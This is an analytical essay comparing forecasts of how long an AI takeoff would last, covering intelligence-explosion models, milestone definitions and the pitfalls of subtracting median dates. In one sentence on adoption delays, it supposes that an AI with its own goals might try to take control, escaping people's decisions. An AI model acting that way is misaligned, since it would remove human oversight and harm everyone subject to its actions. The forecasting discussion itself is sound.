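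Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast is fast enough. In this model, the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. Better AI reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do, but that share never reaches zero. The most that the company could get done with unlimited AI labour is:

maximum research = human researchers × (1 ÷ human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

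The parameter σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6, so each halving of the human-only share multiplies the maximum by about six.

The company also needs AI workers to take advantage of any increase in that maximum. With a fixed supply of chips, it can get more workers only by making AI more efficient to run. Tadepalli therefore asks how many times the maximum and the supply of AI labour each double when total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers are above 1.

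Tadepalli's estimates are 3.45 for the maximum (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for AI labour (0.45 to 2.52). The supply of AI labour is the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulated cases, and progress explodes in 49 percent of them, so the hard tasks are probably not what stops an explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. None of the cases in the slowest fifth lead to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

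This is a serious answer to the weak-links argument, but it relies on an assumption about the tasks in dispute. To estimate how quickly the human-only share shrinks, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with a distribution of how long research tasks take people, and assumes the lengths of the longest tasks follow a particular mathematical curve. If research contains more very long tasks than Tadepalli assumes, or tasks that are hard for reasons other than length, the share shrinks more slowly. The model also leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments and training runs.

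A milestone of exactly 100 percent doesn't suit models like this one, in which some work that only humans can do remains at every finite level of technology. The same is true of Kwa's model for METR, where AI approaches full automation of AI research without reaching it. Kwa's assumptions imply that each tenfold cut in the remaining human share takes roughly 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Moving the final milestone from 99 to 99.9 percent could therefore add as many orders of magnitude as Davidson's entire gap between 20 and 100 percent.

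### The definitions side by side

The main estimates differ in where they start and end, in which work they cover, and in whether the supply of computing power grows during takeoff:

| Forecast | Start | End | Domain | Compute | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily do 20% of tasks | 100% | All cognitive work | Grows | 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily do 20% of tasks | 100% | AI research | Grows | 5 years |
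| Davidson, 2023 | AI in actual use for 20% of tasks | Over 95% | Whole economy | Grows | About 10 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | All cognitive work | Grows | Under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | AI research, then all cognitive work | Fixed | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence | AI research, then all cognitive work | Grows | 5 years |
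| Lifland's own forecast, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence | AI research, then all cognitive work | Grows | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's own forecast, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence | AI research, then all cognitive work | Grows | 1.5 years |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 25 to 50% of tasks, in January 2026 | 99% | AI research | Grows | About 6.5 years |

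Some policy work uses 18 months as the time from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. That figure is left out here because it comes from a hypothetical example.

Davidson's four estimates range from under one year to about ten, although all four describe one person's view of the future. Measuring the automation of AI research instead of all cognitive work lowers Davidson's probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from 50 to 30 percent, because AI research reaches partial automation earlier, while progress is still slow.

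The ten-year figure measures how widely AI is used rather than what it can do. Davidson expects the usual delays in adopting new technology, resistance from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and reluctance to hand over important decisions even to AI that has proved safe. These delays might end abruptly. A company could keep its best AI for its own research until it stopped gaining from doing so, then suddenly put superhuman systems on the market. And if AI had its own goals and tried to take control, its impact would no longer depend on people's decisions about where to use it.

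Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy focuses on the time from AI that is hugely influential but still below human level to AI that matches people. Davidson chose this interval over Bostrom's, which runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, because he considered the disagreement about the earlier interval more important.

Endpoints also explain much of the difference between Davidson's three years and the one year in the AI 2027 forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland start counting when AI is already superhuman at coding and continue well past the point where Davidson stops. The fairest comparison is over the period that both cover, where the two forecasts are close. Davidson expects less than a year from AGI to superintelligence. The median dates in the AI 2027 forecast are July 2027 for AI that can do all AI research, which is not quite AGI, and April 2028 for superintelligence, nine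 months later.

Despite their similar answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland must expect more from better software than Davidson does, because he lets the supply of chips grow and they hold it fixed. Their estimate of how much faster AI gets at research as total research grows was indeed well above his.

Between April and December 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters' estimate of the time from partial to full automation rose from one year to five in their new model. Part of the increase comes only from measuring from a weaker starting milestone, the Automated Coder. The rest comes from them changing their views, mainly about how quickly AI's research taste improves.

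Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same endpoints, so the half-year gap between their forecasts is a real difference of opinion. That gap is small compared with the effect of changing the milestones.

Kwa's estimate is harder to classify. The interval it measures starts later than Davidson's interval for AI research and ends slightly earlier, so it should be shorter for the same course of events. It is actually longer because progress is slower in Kwa's model. However, Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions and may personally expect faster progress.

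### Why two median dates do not give an interval

Forecasters often publish a median date for each milestone, but the difference between two median dates can be far from the median interval between the milestones, especially when the forecasts have long tails. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) contains long-tailed forecasts for the Automated Coder. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070.

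A simplified version of that forecast has three equally likely start dates, 2027, 2030 and 2070. Suppose that takeoff then lasts one, two or ten years, also with equal probability. The median interval is always two years, but the median end date depends on which intervals go with which start dates:

| How start dates and intervals go together | Median end date | Gap between median dates | Median interval |
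|---|---|---|---|
| Early starts have short takeoffs | 2032 | 2 years | 2 years |
| No connection | 2037 | 7 years | 2 years |
| Early starts have long takeoffs | 2037 | 7 years | 2 years |

Someone who knew only the two median dates could conclude that takeoff lasts seven years, although two-thirds of the takeoffs in this example last two years or less.

Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away, which puts it before about mid-February 2029. The two medians are therefore at most about 15 months apart, but that is not necessarily how long Kokotajlo expected takeoff to last.

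The forecasters can avoid this problem because the simulation produces both dates in every run. Halstead applied caps and a minimum for the interval to individual runs. Halstead also gave more weight to runs in which the Automated Coder arrives late, because the model seemed to assign too much probability to its arrival by the early 2030s. If takeoff tends to be longer in those runs, the reweighting also affects the takeoff forecast.

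Forecasts also differ in which futures they leave out. Davidson's probabilities apply only if AGI arrives by 2100, which excludes some of the slowest takeoffs. The AI 2027 forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 but includes cases in which superintelligence comes after 2100.

### Do early takeoffs go faster?

In the AI Futures Model, early dates and short intervals tend to go together. In the December 2025 version, AI's research taste fed back on itself at least as strongly as research did in the AI 2027 forecast in 17 percent of all runs, and in 35 percent of runs where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Some inputs make automation more useful both before and after that milestone, and the forecasters assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding will tend to improve quickly at research taste.

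The growth of computing power also affects how long takeoff lasts. Kwa noticed that a small change to the assumed trend in time horizons lengthened the interval from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. This was odd, because the trend is supposed to affect mainly when the coder arrives. Halstead then delayed the coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The later date seemed to lengthen takeoff because the company's supply of chips was growing more slowly by then. Halstead thought that a change in how quickly coding automation spreads might also contribute a little.

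Kokotajlo doubts that the connection holds in reality and argues that a late takeoff could be extremely fast. If the milestones arrive late, companies will have accumulated vast computing power by then. The first methods to reach the milestones would probably also use that power inefficiently, leaving room for rapid improvement.

One argument depends on how many chips a company owns and the other on how quickly it adds more. A company in 2040 could own far more chips than one in 2028 but add to them more slowly. If AI can keep accelerating through better software alone, Kokotajlo's argument is stronger, because the company can use the chips it already has. If progress depends on a steady supply of new chips, a late takeoff should be slower. The pattern reverses in Davidson's simulation when only the effective-compute gap widens.

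A simpler forecasting method stretches a scenario's whole timeline by one factor, so any slowdown delays the start of takeoff and lengthens takeoff by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. The scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, this would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters did not rely on this calculation alone, because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow and automation to speed up research.

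### Forecasts without a pause

Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have left out deliberate slowdowns. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to pause and governments to reach an international agreement, so they are arguing for a longer takeoff than they forecast.

Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence excludes a deliberate slowdown. But Davidson lists growing concern about risk, and a resulting decision to slow down, among the reasons the interval from 20 to 100 percent might last more than five years. The three-year median thus seems to allow for some chance of a slowdown, which the newer forecasts exclude. Comparing them directly may therefore overstate how fast a takeoff the newer forecasters expect.

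A pause changes the measured length of takeoff only if it falls between the two milestones. A two-year pause in progress just before the Automated Coder would delay superintelligence by about two years but barely change the length of takeoff. The same pause just after the Automated Coder would double Lifland's two-year takeoff to four years, not counting the time needed to restart the research.

### Fixing the time and measuring the progress

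A forecaster can also fix a period of time and estimate how much progress AI would make in it, instead of choosing an end milestone and estimating how long it would take to reach. Davidson and Tom Houlden did this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Forethought published in 2025. They consider the year after AI becomes able to fully automate AI research, meaning that a company could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They then estimate how many years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, AI would make in that year.

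Davidson and Houlden hold the supply of chips fixed and simulate only improvements in software. They draw three uncertain inputs at random, over and over:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| How many times software doubles in efficiency when total research doubles (*r*) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
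| How far software can improve before it reaches its limits | 6 to 16 OOMs | About 10 OOMs |

They estimate about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten.

These are years of *total* progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied only half of that progress. With no new chips, software therefore has to improve at an average of six times its recent pace to produce three years of total progress in one year. Their median initial speed-up is eightfold, which would produce four years of progress in a year if it stayed constant, so the three-year result requires no further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year requires an average of 20 times the recent pace, which would take either a much larger initial speed-up or sustained acceleration.

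Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Davidson and Houlden's median is at the lower end of that range. The AI Futures forecasters object to converting every gain into a larger number of AI workers, as Davidson and Houlden do, and consider the quality of research taste a more natural measure. Ord has a similar reservation about related models, which describe a growing supply of AI labour instead of growing intelligence. Ord thinks they may give a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

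Davidson and Houlden's measure doesn't require a definition of superintelligence or an estimate of how much effective compute it needs, but it still depends on the start milestone. In the invented example with doubling speed, the first year after the 20 percent mark contains about 1.7 years' worth of progress at the original pace. If the year starts at the 80 percent mark instead, the calculation has no finite answer, because progress becomes infinite after 66 days. Davidson and Houlden rule out such results by limiting how far software can improve.

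The measure also depends on what counts as the recent pace. If the pace of progress has already doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, a forecast would report the same improvement as six years of progress using the old pace as its baseline, or three years using the new one.

These years also differ from the human-only years in the AI 2027 forecast, which measure work by a workforce of constant size on problems that keep getting harder. The three steps in that forecast add up to 118 human-only years, which can't be compared directly with ten years of progress. They raise the total amount of research from about 11 years' worth to about 129, or roughly three and a half doublings. If a growing field had been doubling its total research every four years, the same progress would count as only about 14 years at the recent pace.
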